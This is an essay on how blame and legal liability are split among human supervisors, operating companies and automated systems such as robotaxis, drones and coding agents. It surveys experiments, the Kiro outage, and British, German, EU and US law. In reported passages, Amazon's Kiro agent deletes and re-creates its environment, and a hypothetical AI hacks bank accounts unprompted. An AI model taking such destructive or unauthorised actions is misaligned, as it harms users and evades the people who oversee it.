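| 1: four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2: human and machine sharing control | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3: as in 2, but the choice is between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4: story presented as a news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5: as in 4, with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

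The first four studies recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The last study is the best guide to what the American public thinks, and its gap is tiny, so citing the 17-point figure as the size of the bias would be a mistake.

The ratings in the preprint *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) also show where the gap in the first study came from. A human who failed to correct the primary driver received a blame rating of about 73 when that driver was a machine and 74 when it was another human, so working with a machine did not increase the human's blame. But a machine that was driving was rated 57 with a human monitor and 68 with a machine monitor, so the human's presence reduced the machine's blame by about 11 points. These results support the second complaint, that companies get off too lightly, much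 better than they support the first.

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) varied how able the driver was to prevent the crash, which Awad and colleagues had not done. They showed each of 250 people one of five stories. In every story, a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time suddenly asked the driver to take over, the driver failed, and the car crashed. The driver had been paying full attention in one story and was distracted in the other four, for a short or a long time, either by choice (looking for a podcast, for example) or because their mind had wandered.

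Participants understood that distraction made the driver less able to respond. They rated a distracted driver's awareness about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale, and lower awareness went with lower ability to take control. But the ability they attributed to the driver had no significant effect on how responsible they held the driver. They also did not excuse the driver more for mind-wandering than for listening to a podcast. Overall, they rated the car's responsibility about 65 points below the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points below the driver's.

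This is better evidence that people blame supervisors for things they could not control, but many people regard distraction as a fault in itself, so it would be strange for them to excuse drivers because it made them less able to respond. The small effect of distraction is more telling, since it added only about 10 points to the driver's responsibility. Participants apparently held the driver mostly responsible even when the driver had been watching the road and still could not take over in time.

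People who watch someone else work with a machine may judge that person's responsibility differently from the person doing the work. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, tested this with 60 engineering students in pairs. One student, the actor, judged from the height of a rectangle whether a factory item was defective, with help from an automated alert. The other watched from behind. Each pair did 100 trials with an alert about as good as the actor's own judgement and 100 with a much better one. By their measure of a person's unique contribution to the outcome, an actor who used the alerts perfectly would be 69 per cent responsible with the weaker alert and 12 per cent with the better one.

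Actors behaved much as the model predicted, and actors and observers gave similar overall ratings of how responsible the actor was. When outcomes were bad, however, actors tended to blame the alert system more than their own limitations, while observers made too little allowance for what the system could do. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may therefore blame workers who were right to trust a good system. In an earlier study of a factory control room, they and their colleagues found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified. Because actors are also too easy on themselves, a supervisor's own account of who was at fault needs checking too.

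### When the machine chooses the means

Blame shifts toward the system when it acts more independently. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told 50 people about a user who instructs an AI system to make money and a system that does so by hacking bank accounts, which the user never suggested. Participants gave the AI an average of 78 points of blame out of 100 and the user 45. In a second study, participants gave the user 87 points and the AI 47 when the user had told the system to hack the accounts.

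A later version is closer to sparse supervision. The user gives the instruction and then leaves the system unsupervised, and a developer has skipped security tests that might have predicted the hacking. Participants blamed this user significantly less than the one in the original story, which mentioned neither the developer nor the lack of supervision. Hearing about the developer seems to move blame away from the person supposed to be in charge. This fits Elish's point about early news coverage, where the user or operator is often the only human mentioned.

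Other studies suggest that the bias against humans is far from universal. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, whether human or machine. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of legal decisions, the human's perceived responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale as the AI's part in the decision grew.

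However, participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* judged the supervisor of a supervised AI or robot more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a completely autonomous one. A company that advertises human oversight may therefore increase its supervisors' share of the blame, even if the oversight is ineffective.

Supervisors' own feelings are no better a guide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, the last of which always ended in a crash. An automated assistant left each person six, four, two or one of the possible actions to choose from. People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, which seems right, but people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. Faas and colleagues warn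 that a designer could exploit this by adding a pseudo-choice, an option that could not really help, to make the overseer feel responsible without giving them any more power to prevent the crash.

### Amazon and the Kiro incident

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was disrupted for a reported 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the incident, reported that AWS engineers had let Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and re-create the environment it was working in. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises the allegation.

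In a rebuttal quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said the interruption was "the result of user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Amazon also said the interruption was brief and extremely limited and, according to GeekWire, that it affected a single service in one region. It told the Financial Times that AI was involved only by coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo responded that although a person could have made this error, an AI agent made it in this case.

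Amazon has a reasonable point, because an agent can delete only what somebody has given it permission to delete, and people commonly gave software too much access long before AI agents existed. But "user error" suggests that the engineer at the keyboard was at fault, and other people shaped what that engineer could do. The Decoder, following the Financial Times, reports that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers did not need the usual second person's approval for the changes. Engadget reports that managers had also set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use of the tool.

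After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems. The change shows that AWS had the power to add this safeguard, though it does not prove that AWS was negligent in leaving it out before.

Amazon does not always blame people. It blamed a longer outage that October on a bug in its automation software. But it sells Kiro by subscription, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that cleared the tool. The incident looks like a mild moral crumple zone, because Amazon's explanation protected the technology at a user's expense. However, the public statement did not identify the user, and the engineer who ran Kiro may have been careless.

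### Telling misplaced blame from deserved blame

A supervisor who was asleep can claim to be a moral crumple zone as easily as one who was overwhelmed. Elish gives no test for telling the two apart, though her cases suggest what one would need to cover.

A supervisor deserves no blame only if a competent, attentive person with the same information, time, training and workload would probably have failed too. The Three Mile Island operators nearly meet this condition because their instruments gave misleading readings. Vasquez does not meet it if the NTSB was right that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. The Air France pilots are a hard case. They had minutes to recover from a stall, and stall recovery is a basic flying skill, but they had little practice because the automation did most of their flying. It seems fair to compare them with pilots of similar experience when deciding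 how much to blame them, and with better-trained pilots when deciding what the airline should change.

Showing that a supervisor is carrying someone else's share of the blame requires different evidence. Another party must have set the conditions that made the failure likely, must have known about the danger or had good reason to, and must have escaped the consequences that fell on the supervisor. Uber's managers knew that operators broke the phone rules and still sent Vasquez out alone, but prosecutors charged only her. This justifies blaming Uber even if every criticism of Vasquez is correct, and the remedy is to pursue Uber as well rather than to let her off.

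Separating the two complaints addresses most of the worry that talk of crumple zones excuses real carelessness. But supervisors who expect every mistake to be blamed on the design still have less reason to pay attention.

Investigators of remote assistance failures should often be able to tell which kind of case they are dealing with. If Waymo's logs include the images, investigators could show what the Austin agent saw to 50 other certified agents, mixed in with routine requests and with the same few seconds to reply. If 30 of them also answered "No", the fault would lie mainly in the images, the question or the training. If all 50 answered "Yes", the agent would be much harder to describe as a moral crumple zone, although Waymo would still have to explain why one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

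## The case for making companies answer for both machine and supervisor

No matter how the 50 agents in such a test answered, Waymo made the choices that turned one person's error into a traffic violation. It wrote the question, decided what the agent could see, certified the agent to answer, and let the car move based on a single answer.

The third view of responsibility holds that the operating company should answer for the harm whether the machine or the supervisor failed, so that the victim need not prove which. Its supporters argue that the company should bear the losses because it keeps the savings when each supervisor covers more cars. They also argue that the company can reduce the danger in ways a supervisor cannot, because it sets the supervision ratio, chooses the interface, trains the staff and decides when a car should call for a human. The company can also buy insurance and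 spread the cost over millions of trips, whereas damages for one serious injury would bankrupt most supervisors.

Making companies answer for both machine and supervisor mostly means making them pay compensation. A company can owe compensation even if nobody in it deserves blame, so this view is easier to defend than a claim about moral guilt. Accepting it also doesn't settle whether the supervisor did anything wrong.

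### The cheapest cost avoider

The economic version of the argument comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he proposed that accident law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This means allowing some accidents, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do. Calabresi suggested placing the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent such accidents at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to spend on prevention until another dollar of precaution would save less than a dollar of harm.

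Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff argued in 1972 that a court only has to decide which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Under this test, a court wouldn't have to work out the best precautions for a robotaxi fleet, which it would struggle to do.

In Austin, that party looks like Waymo. The agent could perhaps have studied the images for longer, though this would have increased the handling time that Waymo measures. Waymo could have put the question to a second agent, programmed the car to wait whenever its own cameras detected a stop arm, or kept its cars off the street while the bus was on its route. It can also use its logs to find out how often agents misjudge school buses, and it can estimate what each change would cost. An agent who sees one request at a time cannot make that comparison.

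Under this test, the company isn't always so clearly responsible. A supervisor who watches television through a shift could have avoided the harm with almost no effort, and no interface prevents every lapse. The company still selects, schedules and disciplines its staff, which is a reason to make it pay, but a weaker one than when the harm comes from a decision about staffing levels.

### Doubling the ratio

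Suppose a company that bears only some of the harm from its accidents is considering doubling the number of machines each supervisor watches. This would save $1.5 million a year in wages but add $2 million a year in expected harm, which is the cost of each possible accident multiplied by its probability, summed over the year. The change would be a net loss of $500,000 a year across everyone affected.

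A company that has to pay for all the harm will not double the ratio, because it would save $1.5 million a year but pay $2 million. If it can leave 40 per cent of the harm to contractors or to victims who never recover their losses, it pays only $1.2 million. Doubling the ratio then makes it $300,000 a year better off, so it goes ahead, and other people are $800,000 a year worse off.

In general, if the change saves *S* and adds expected harm *H*, and the company can leave a fraction *f* of the harm on others, it profits from the change whenever *S* > (1 − *f*)*H*. With these figures, the change becomes profitable once *f* passes 25 per cent. This can happen without anyone at the company being reckless. If a court makes the supervisor pay part of the damages, that part counts towards *f*. The supervisor has no say over the ratio, so shifting damages to them makes the bad decision more likely.

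If a contractor that supplies supervisors expects to pay damages, it will charge the company more, and the company will bear the cost. This requires the contractor to have enough money or insurance to pay, and to understand how the ratio of machines to supervisors affects the risk. A contractor with few assets may go bankrupt instead. The economist Steven Shavell called such defendants judgment-proof, because the threat of damages cannot deter anyone beyond the value of what they own. Most individual supervisors are also judgment-proof.

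Insurance can bring the problem back if the premium stays the same whatever the ratio, because the company then loses most of its reason to care about the extra $2 million. The insurer therefore has to know how the fleet is run and charge accordingly. Slaughter and May reports in *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* that the British government is considering wider access to vehicle data for insurers, partly so they can price the risk. The firm also expects that fleet policies may cover remote human intervention.

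### How carefully, and how much

Under ordinary negligence law, a company would decline to double the ratio if a court would find that unreasonable and make the company pay for all the resulting harm. But the court would need to know how much the company saved and how much danger it added. Companies guard such figures, as Senator Markey found, and although a victim's lawyers can demand the records in a lawsuit, that is slow and expensive. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness, so the court needs to establish only that the fleet caused the harm. The company can use its own figures to weigh the savings against the harm it would have to pay for.

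Shavell found a second difference in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). He distinguished how carefully someone does a thing (the level of care) from how much of it they do (the level of activity). Courts deciding negligence usually look only at care. A company that takes reasonable care therefore pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and has no reason to consider them when it decides how many cars to run, or where. Strict liability gives it a reason, because it has to pay for those accidents too.

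The Austin school district's dispute with Waymo was partly about activity, meaning whether its cars should be driving at a given time and place. A court could readily consider whether Waymo had taken reasonable care in repairing its software. It would be much less likely to consider whether an empty car needed to be on East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on a school morning, which is close to the question the district raised.

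Strict liability has drawbacks in the same analysis. It gives potential victims less reason to be careful, so it usually comes with a rule that reduces a careless victim's award. It could also penalise driverless fleets unfairly. A fleet would pay for every accident it causes, while the human drivers it competes with pay only when they are at fault in most American states. This difference could keep the more dangerous drivers on the road. An economist would apply strict liability to both, as Germany largely does, rather than excuse the fleet.

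### Two routes to the company's money

American victims can already sue the company on two grounds, vicarious liability for a negligent supervisor and product liability for defective software, a defective interface or a badly designed prompt. The victim of a crash like the one in Austin could argue both that the agent answered carelessly and that a safe design would not have relied on one answer.

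Both routes have weak points. Vicarious liability is less certain for agents who work for vendors, as Waymo's Philippine agents do. A court may disregard the contract if the company controls how the work is done, and a victim could cite Waymo's power to certify and decertify agents as evidence of that control. Product liability avoids that dispute but usually requires experts to examine the software in detail. In Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Koopman calls product liability "too heavyweight, too expensive" and unlikely to favour individual victims. Susanna Gallun, a lawyer at the University of Texas at Austin, says in the same article that autonomous vehicle companies prefer product liability to negligence.

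That preference should worry supporters of company liability. Even when the law holds the company responsible, victims can bear much of the loss themselves if the only way to prove a claim costs more than the claim is worth. Those unrecovered losses are part of the 40 per cent in the example.

The two routes to liability also let a company blame the supervisor when the victim faults the software, and vice versa. If the company must answer for both, it gains nothing by shifting the blame.

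### Britain

The Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform in England and Wales, considered this problem in *Remote Driving* (2023). The paper is about people who control vehicles from a distance, but it also covers remote assistance. It lists the parties that might be at fault after a crash: the driver, the organisation, the mobile network, the makers of the hardware and software, or a hacker. If the connection drops and the car's software then fails to stop it safely, the victim may face several companies that all blame one another. A victim who sues the wrong one may have to pay its legal costs.

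The Commission proposes that every licensed operator carry no-fault insurance. The insurer would pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This extends a rule in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer of an automated vehicle must pay if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The Commission did not want compensation to depend on whether a remote worker was assisting or driving at the moment of the crash, because that can be hard to establish.

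The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which deals with regulation and criminal law, divides responsibility between two organisations. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer, answers for how the vehicle drives, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. Section 12 gives that operator "general responsibility for the detection of, and response to, problems". The operator must have a good reputation and sound finances, and regulators will be able to fine it for breaking the licensing rules, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

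Much of this is not yet in operation. Section 12 only gives ministers the power to create the licensing scheme, and most of the Act still depended on further regulations in July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A permit scheme for driverless passenger services began in May, but London's first robotaxi service, which runs Wayve's cars on Uber, operates under ordinary private hire licences that require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that no company had yet launched a fully driverless passenger service in Europe. The British arrangement looks well designed, but no serious accident has tested it.

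Under the Act, a person at the controls of an automated car generally commits no offence if the car drives badly while driving itself. Remote supervisors don't get this protection from prosecution, because section 46 requires the person to be in the vehicle. Remote assistants need it less, since they are not drivers and most driving offences do not apply to them. The Commission gives the example of an assistant who labels an obstacle as a plastic bag when the bag is full of concrete. If someone died, prosecutors could charge the assistant with gross negligence manslaughter, but only for conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad". They could also charge the assistant with breaching an employee's general duty to take reasonable care for other people's safety, though the safety regulator rarely prosecutes employees when the employer is mainly responsible.

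Remote drivers are more exposed to prosecution, so the Commission proposed a new defence for them. A remote driver would be not guilty if a competent and careful remote driver in the same circumstances, such as a poor signal or a badly designed workstation, would not have known of the problem or would not have avoided the offence. The defence would not help someone who failed to look at a clear alert on the screen. If the defence succeeded, the regulator would investigate the company. This is close to the 50-agent test, and is a good way to protect supervisors without excusing carelessness.

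The government has since set out a principle that could shift more responsibility to operators. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, envisages that remote assistance should not be safety-critical and that the driving system should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If regulators enforce this principle, an operator that lets a remote assistant's answer decide whether a car passes a school bus will break it even if the assistant makes no mistake. The call for evidence also invites views on how many vehicles one assistant should support.

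### Germany

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, allows driverless cars in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" oversees them. The supervisor must be a natural person who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres remotely. When the car cannot continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre and supplies the data the supervisor needs to judge it. The supervisor must also respond to warnings from the car and contact the passengers if it stops. The car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people and bring itself to a safe state instead. Waymo describes its cars' similar ability to reject advice as a safeguard.

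The vehicle's keeper, which for a robotaxi would normally be the operating company, is liable for accidents even without proof of fault, as keepers of ordinary cars are. For autonomous driving, the limit on this liability is €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, twice the usual figure. The keeper must also insure the supervisor and make sure that somebody performs the supervisor's duties. The manufacturer must separately show that the system is safe.

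A technical supervisor can still be personally liable for negligence. But German law does not presume that the supervisor was at fault, as it does with drivers, because the supervisor is not legally the driver. Having specific duties makes it easier to show whether a supervisor did the job properly, which can help or hurt the individual.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. The directive will cover products companies place on the market after that date, so older vehicles and software will largely stay under the old rules.

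The new directive treats software as a product. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if a defect injures someone, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if a third party's mistake contributed to the harm. If a defective robotaxi hit a child after a human remote agent gave a wrong answer, the manufacturer would still owe the child full compensation. The directive does not make the remote agent liable, because the agent did not make the product, but the child could still sue the agent under national negligence law.

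The directive may not cover harm caused by sparse supervision. It is about developers, so a company that only operates someone else's vehicles may fall outside it. A robotaxi that is dangerous only when there are too few supervisors may also not count as defective. Victims would then have to rely on other law, such as Germany's rules for vehicle keepers.

The directive also doesn't compensate people who only lose money, which is the most likely harm from many software agents. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves the losses of its AI agent with the client. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI when somebody was at fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for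 trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to do so. A Green member argued against excusing harm from AI as innovation, since nobody excuses an exploding phone charger that way.

### American states

Several American states decided early that a remote human is not the driver. Florida's statute makes the driving system the operator under traffic law. The 2017 Texas statute makes the system's owner the operator, which is more useful because police can fine an owner. Gallun told Yoshida that such laws replace the liability of drivers with that of manufacturers and businesses.

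Gallun calls it a grey zone who is liable when a remote assistant's bad advice causes a crash. In Texas, the assistant would probably not receive the traffic ticket, but a victim could still try to sue the assistant and the employer for negligence. Texas has since tightened its control of the companies with new rules that require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

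Alabama took nearly the opposite approach. It treats someone who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as the vehicle's operator under traffic and criminal law, just like a driver in the cab. Gallun points out that this person might be in the Philippines without an Alabama licence. The company can still be vicariously liable and the manufacturer can still face a product claim, so Alabama adds liability for the individual without releasing the companies. The rule is sensible for people who actually drive, but it would create the moral crumple zone that Elish describes if applied to people who only answer questions.

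California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, applies to AI in general and bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not create a new right to sue. Defendants may still dispute what caused the harm, dispute whether they could have foreseen it, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. A company therefore could not avoid liability by arguing that its software agent acted autonomously, but it could still blame the employee supervising the agent. Amazon's "user error" explanation for the Kiro incident is such an argument. The word "used" may also cover individual supervisors, who then could not use the autonomy defense either.

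### The drone rule

American drone regulation is moving responsibility from pilots to companies. The existing rule for small drones makes a remote pilot directly responsible for each flight. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a new rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Its details may change, because the final version was due by 7 December 2026 and was still under White House review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

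The proposal makes the operator, usually a company, responsible for its drones. A flight coordinator would monitor flights and intervene when necessary, and could oversee several aircraft at once, according to AirData's *Part 108*. An operations supervisor would manage the whole operation. According to Crowell's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA would therefore often have no certificate to suspend if either made a mistake.

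The proposal does leave one person, the operations supervisor, exposed to blame. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA's description of the supervisor as "directly responsible for and the final authority" on safe operation of all the aircraft. Aviation rules have long used similar words for pilots. Giving the role to a manager is an improvement if the manager can hire more coordinators or ground the fleet. But if senior executives control the budget and the schedule, the manager could become the next person blamed for other people's decisions. Part 108 also concerns compliance with safety rules and would leave most claims for damages to ordinary accident law.

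### If the company pays, will supervisors take less care?

Defenders of personal blame object that supervisors have less reason to concentrate if they know the company will pay, and that some failures are easy for a supervisor to avoid but hard for a company to detect.

Supervisors would still face consequences, since employers can retrain or dismiss them and prosecutors can charge them in the worst cases. Making them liable for damages would add little, because few could pay. The company would have a stronger reason to check that its supervisors stay attentive. The threat of prosecution did not keep Vasquez watching the road in Tempe, and Uber's managers rarely reviewed the cabin videos that could have revealed her inattention. Her case shows that the threat of prosecution is a poor substitute for company checks, though one case cannot show how many drivers the threat keeps attentive.

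The more serious worry is that companies would discipline staff too harshly. A company that pays for every error may dismiss people for honest mistakes, and the remaining staff may then hide theirs. Waymo's "instant decertification" policy could have this effect. Company liability therefore needs rules that protect supervisors who report problems, but none of the laws described above makes this protection central.

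### Developer against operating company

Two companies may be involved, as when a developer sells its driving system to a taxi firm that hires its own supervisors. After a crash, the developer would blame the firm for employing too few supervisors, and the firm would blame the developer for software that alerted them too late. Both might be right. The reasoning behind the cheapest cost avoider suggests that each company should pay for its own decisions, the taxi firm for bad staffing and the developer for bad alerts. In practice, staffing and alerts interact, since the right number of supervisors depends on how often the software needs help.

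The British solution of paying the victim first is the best reply to this. It moves the dispute to a later stage, between an insurer and companies that can afford lawyers. The companies can also agree in advance who will pay for which kinds of failure, which they can't do with a pedestrian. How a court should calculate their shares if they don't agree is a separate question.

Such a dispute needs better records than most vehicles keep. The Law Commission cites a study by the insurer Allianz in which data stored to the American standard, which covers the five seconds before a crash, could resolve only 42 per cent of injury accidents. NHTSA found that investigators would need 20 seconds of data to understand 90 per cent of crashes. Even 20 seconds may miss the start of an exchange with a remote assistant. The Commission wants regulators to set standards for keeping data as a condition of the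 operator's licence, and to require operators to share it with insurers when a claim depends on it. For remote assistance, the record should include the images the supervisor saw, so that investigators can tell whether the supervisor misjudged a clear image or was sent a poor one.

### Small firms and people who run their own agents

The argument for company liability depends on the company having money, data and control over the design. A freelance programmer who runs 20 software agents overnight has little of any of these. The programmer is both the operating company and the supervisor, so no employer can pay instead.

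Licensing is a partial answer for physical systems. Britain's requirement that operators have sound finances, together with compulsory insurance, should keep out those that could never pay for a serious accident. It will also keep out some small firms that would have been careful, which large companies may welcome. Requiring a licence from everyone who runs a software agent would be excessive, because most agents only edit files.

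For software agents, it makes more sense to divide responsibility by who makes each decision. The programmer decides how many agents to run, what they can access and whether to check their work, and should answer for those choices. The developer decides what the agent does by default, when it asks for permission and how clearly it describes what it is about to do. The developer also learns from many customers' accidents, whereas each customer may see only one. If an agent deletes a client's database after asking an ambiguous question, the developer can prevent similar accidents more easily than its customers can. The developer no longer has that advantage if the programmer switched off every permission request to save time.

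## The case for dividing responsibility by shares

A programmer who never checks an agent's work and a developer who designed an ambiguous permission request can both contribute to the loss of the same database. A court could make one of them pay for the whole loss, or it could find the programmer 30 per cent responsible and the developer 70 per cent, and make each pay that share. Lawyers call the second approach apportionment, and defenders of the fourth view want courts to use it for fleets of cars and drones as well.

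Supporters of shares can accept much of what the other three sides say. A supervisor who watches television on duty is at fault, and so is a manager who knows about it and does nothing. If the law makes only one of them pay, the other has less reason to be careful. Shares also let a court treat a small mistake as small. A remote agent who misread one image out of hundreds can be partly responsible for a crash.

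### How courts set the percentages

Civil liability was once all-or-nothing, as Barker describes in *Apportionment in Private Law*, but courts now often divide it. The main American guide is the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. The Institute wrote the volume on apportionment in response to the nearly universal adoption of comparative liability. Its restatements bind a court only if the court adopts them.

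Section 8 of that volume lists two factors for assigning percentages. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they were aware of the risk or indifferent to it, and whether they intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The section gives no formula for combining these factors. After hearing the evidence, a jury assigns percentages that add up to 100.

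Suppose again that the Austin car had struck a child. To judge the agent's conduct, the jury would want to know what the agent could see and for how long. An honest misreading of a blurred image would add little to the agent's share, far less than answering without looking. Waymo's awareness of the risk would probably raise its own share, because it had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier and the district had reported further incidents after the repair, while the agent may not have known about any of this.

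The causal connection is harder to assess. If the car would have waited until someone answered, the agent's "No" contributed a great deal, as did Waymo's decision to let a car proceed on a single answer. If the car would soon have set off anyway, the agent contributed less and Waymo more.

English and Scottish courts use a similar test. Under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, a court reduces a careless victim's damages by the amount it considers "just and equitable" given the victim's share in the responsibility. Judges consider how blameworthy each party was and how much each party's conduct contributed to the damage, which they call its "causative potency". In England and Wales, a separate Act of 1978 governs how defendants divide the damages among themselves.

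The test leaves a lot of room for disagreement. In the UK Supreme Court case *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015), a 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on a Scottish country road at dusk, stepped out from behind it and ran into the path of a car. The driver had seen the bus but kept going at about 50 mph, when a reasonable speed was between 30 and 40. He could not have stopped once she appeared, but if he had been driving at a reasonable speed, she would have got across before he reached her. The trial judge put her share of the responsibility at 90 per cent. Nobody disputed the facts on appeal, but the first appeal court cut her share to 70 per cent, and the Supreme Court cut it to 50 by three votes to two.

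Lord Reed, writing for the majority, accepted that no apportionment can be "demonstrably correct" and called the exercise "somewhat rough and ready". He thought the difficulty went beyond measurement, because the driver had breached a duty to the girl while the girl had neglected her own safety, and these are different kinds of fault. Responsibility is easier to divide between two parties who both harmed somebody else, as in cases about supervisors and companies. But a jury may still have to compare unlike things if the supervisor was careless and the manufacturer is liable for a product defect without having been careless.

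One witness to the Scottish accident, in a Land Rover behind the bus, told the police that the girl was 100 per cent responsible. Lord Hodge, who dissented from the final figure, observed that the witnesses seemed to have concentrated on the immediate circumstances. They saw a child run into the road, and the driver's earlier failure to slow down made less of an impression. An investigator who begins with a remote agent's wrong answer could likewise give too little weight to a staffing decision made six months earlier.

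### Last clear chance

The law once had a rule that encouraged this mistake. It grew out of another harsh rule, under which victims who were at all careless recovered nothing. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) traces that older rule through the Pennsylvania courts. Judges looked for ways around it, and an English court found one in *Davies v Mann* (1842).

The owner of a donkey had tied its front feet together and left it to graze on a public road. A wagon came down a slight slope at what a witness called a "smartish pace", with the driver some distance behind his horses, and ran over the donkey. Although the owner had been careless to leave a hobbled animal there, the court let him recover its full value because the driver could have avoided hitting it by taking ordinary care. One of the judges said that otherwise a man could justify driving over somebody asleep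 in the road.

American courts developed this into the doctrine of last clear chance, under which the party with the last opportunity to avert the harm bore full responsibility for it. The doctrine makes some sense, because whoever comes last usually knows most about the immediate danger and can often prevent the harm with little effort, as the wagon driver could have done by slowing down.

But the timing of a mistake is a poor measure of fault. A slightly careless driver could owe a grossly careless victim full damages because the driver's mistake came two seconds later. Courts also had to decide who came last when both parties were making mistakes at once, and whether a chance to prevent the accident counted if the person had not noticed it. The rule also gave the earlier party little reason to take care if someone else would probably be able to step in.

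Once courts could divide the loss, they no longer needed the last clear chance rule to compensate careless victims. The Florida Supreme Court abandoned the rule in 1973, when it adopted comparative fault in *Hoffman v Jones*, and California's did the same two years later. Timing can still affect the percentages. In *Stapley v Gypsum Mines* (1953), which the UK Supreme Court discusses, an employer told two miners to bring down a dangerous roof and not to work under it until they had. They gave up, and one of them went to work under the roof and died when it fell. The House of Lords put his share at 80 per cent because he alone was at fault at the end, whereas a strict last-chance rule would have made it 100.

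Last clear chance was a rule about victims and defendants, but defendants can use the same reasoning against each other. When a company installs a human supervisor, that person nearly always has the last chance to prevent a crash, at least on paper. The company can then argue that the supervisor caused the crash and that its own earlier choices were only background conditions. If a court accepts this, the supervisor is held responsible as the wagon driver was, despite having 40 vehicles to watch at once.

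Judges had partly answered this argument even under the old rule. In *British Columbia Electric Railway v Loach* (1916), a tram hit a cart whose occupants had not looked before crossing the line. The tram's driver saw them and braked, and would have stopped in time if the brakes had worked properly. The company argued that the victim's own carelessness had caused his death. The Privy Council held the company liable, because its bad brakes had taken away the driver's last chance to avoid the collision, and it could not use the loss of that chance as a defence. A company does something similar when it gives a supervisor too many screens to watch, or an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

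### Benavides v Tesla

In 2025, a Florida jury had to divide responsibility for a fatal crash between an inattentive driver and the maker of the automation he was using. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who had stopped to look at the stars. She died, and he was severely injured.

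McGee settled with the victims separately. Tesla had settled many similar cases or persuaded judges to dismiss them, but it rejected a $60 million settlement offer in this one (Fortune, 2025).

At trial, the plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, use a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which defends Tesla, lists these three missing features. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked car, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said afterwards that the car had neither alerted McGee nor engaged its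 emergency brakes.

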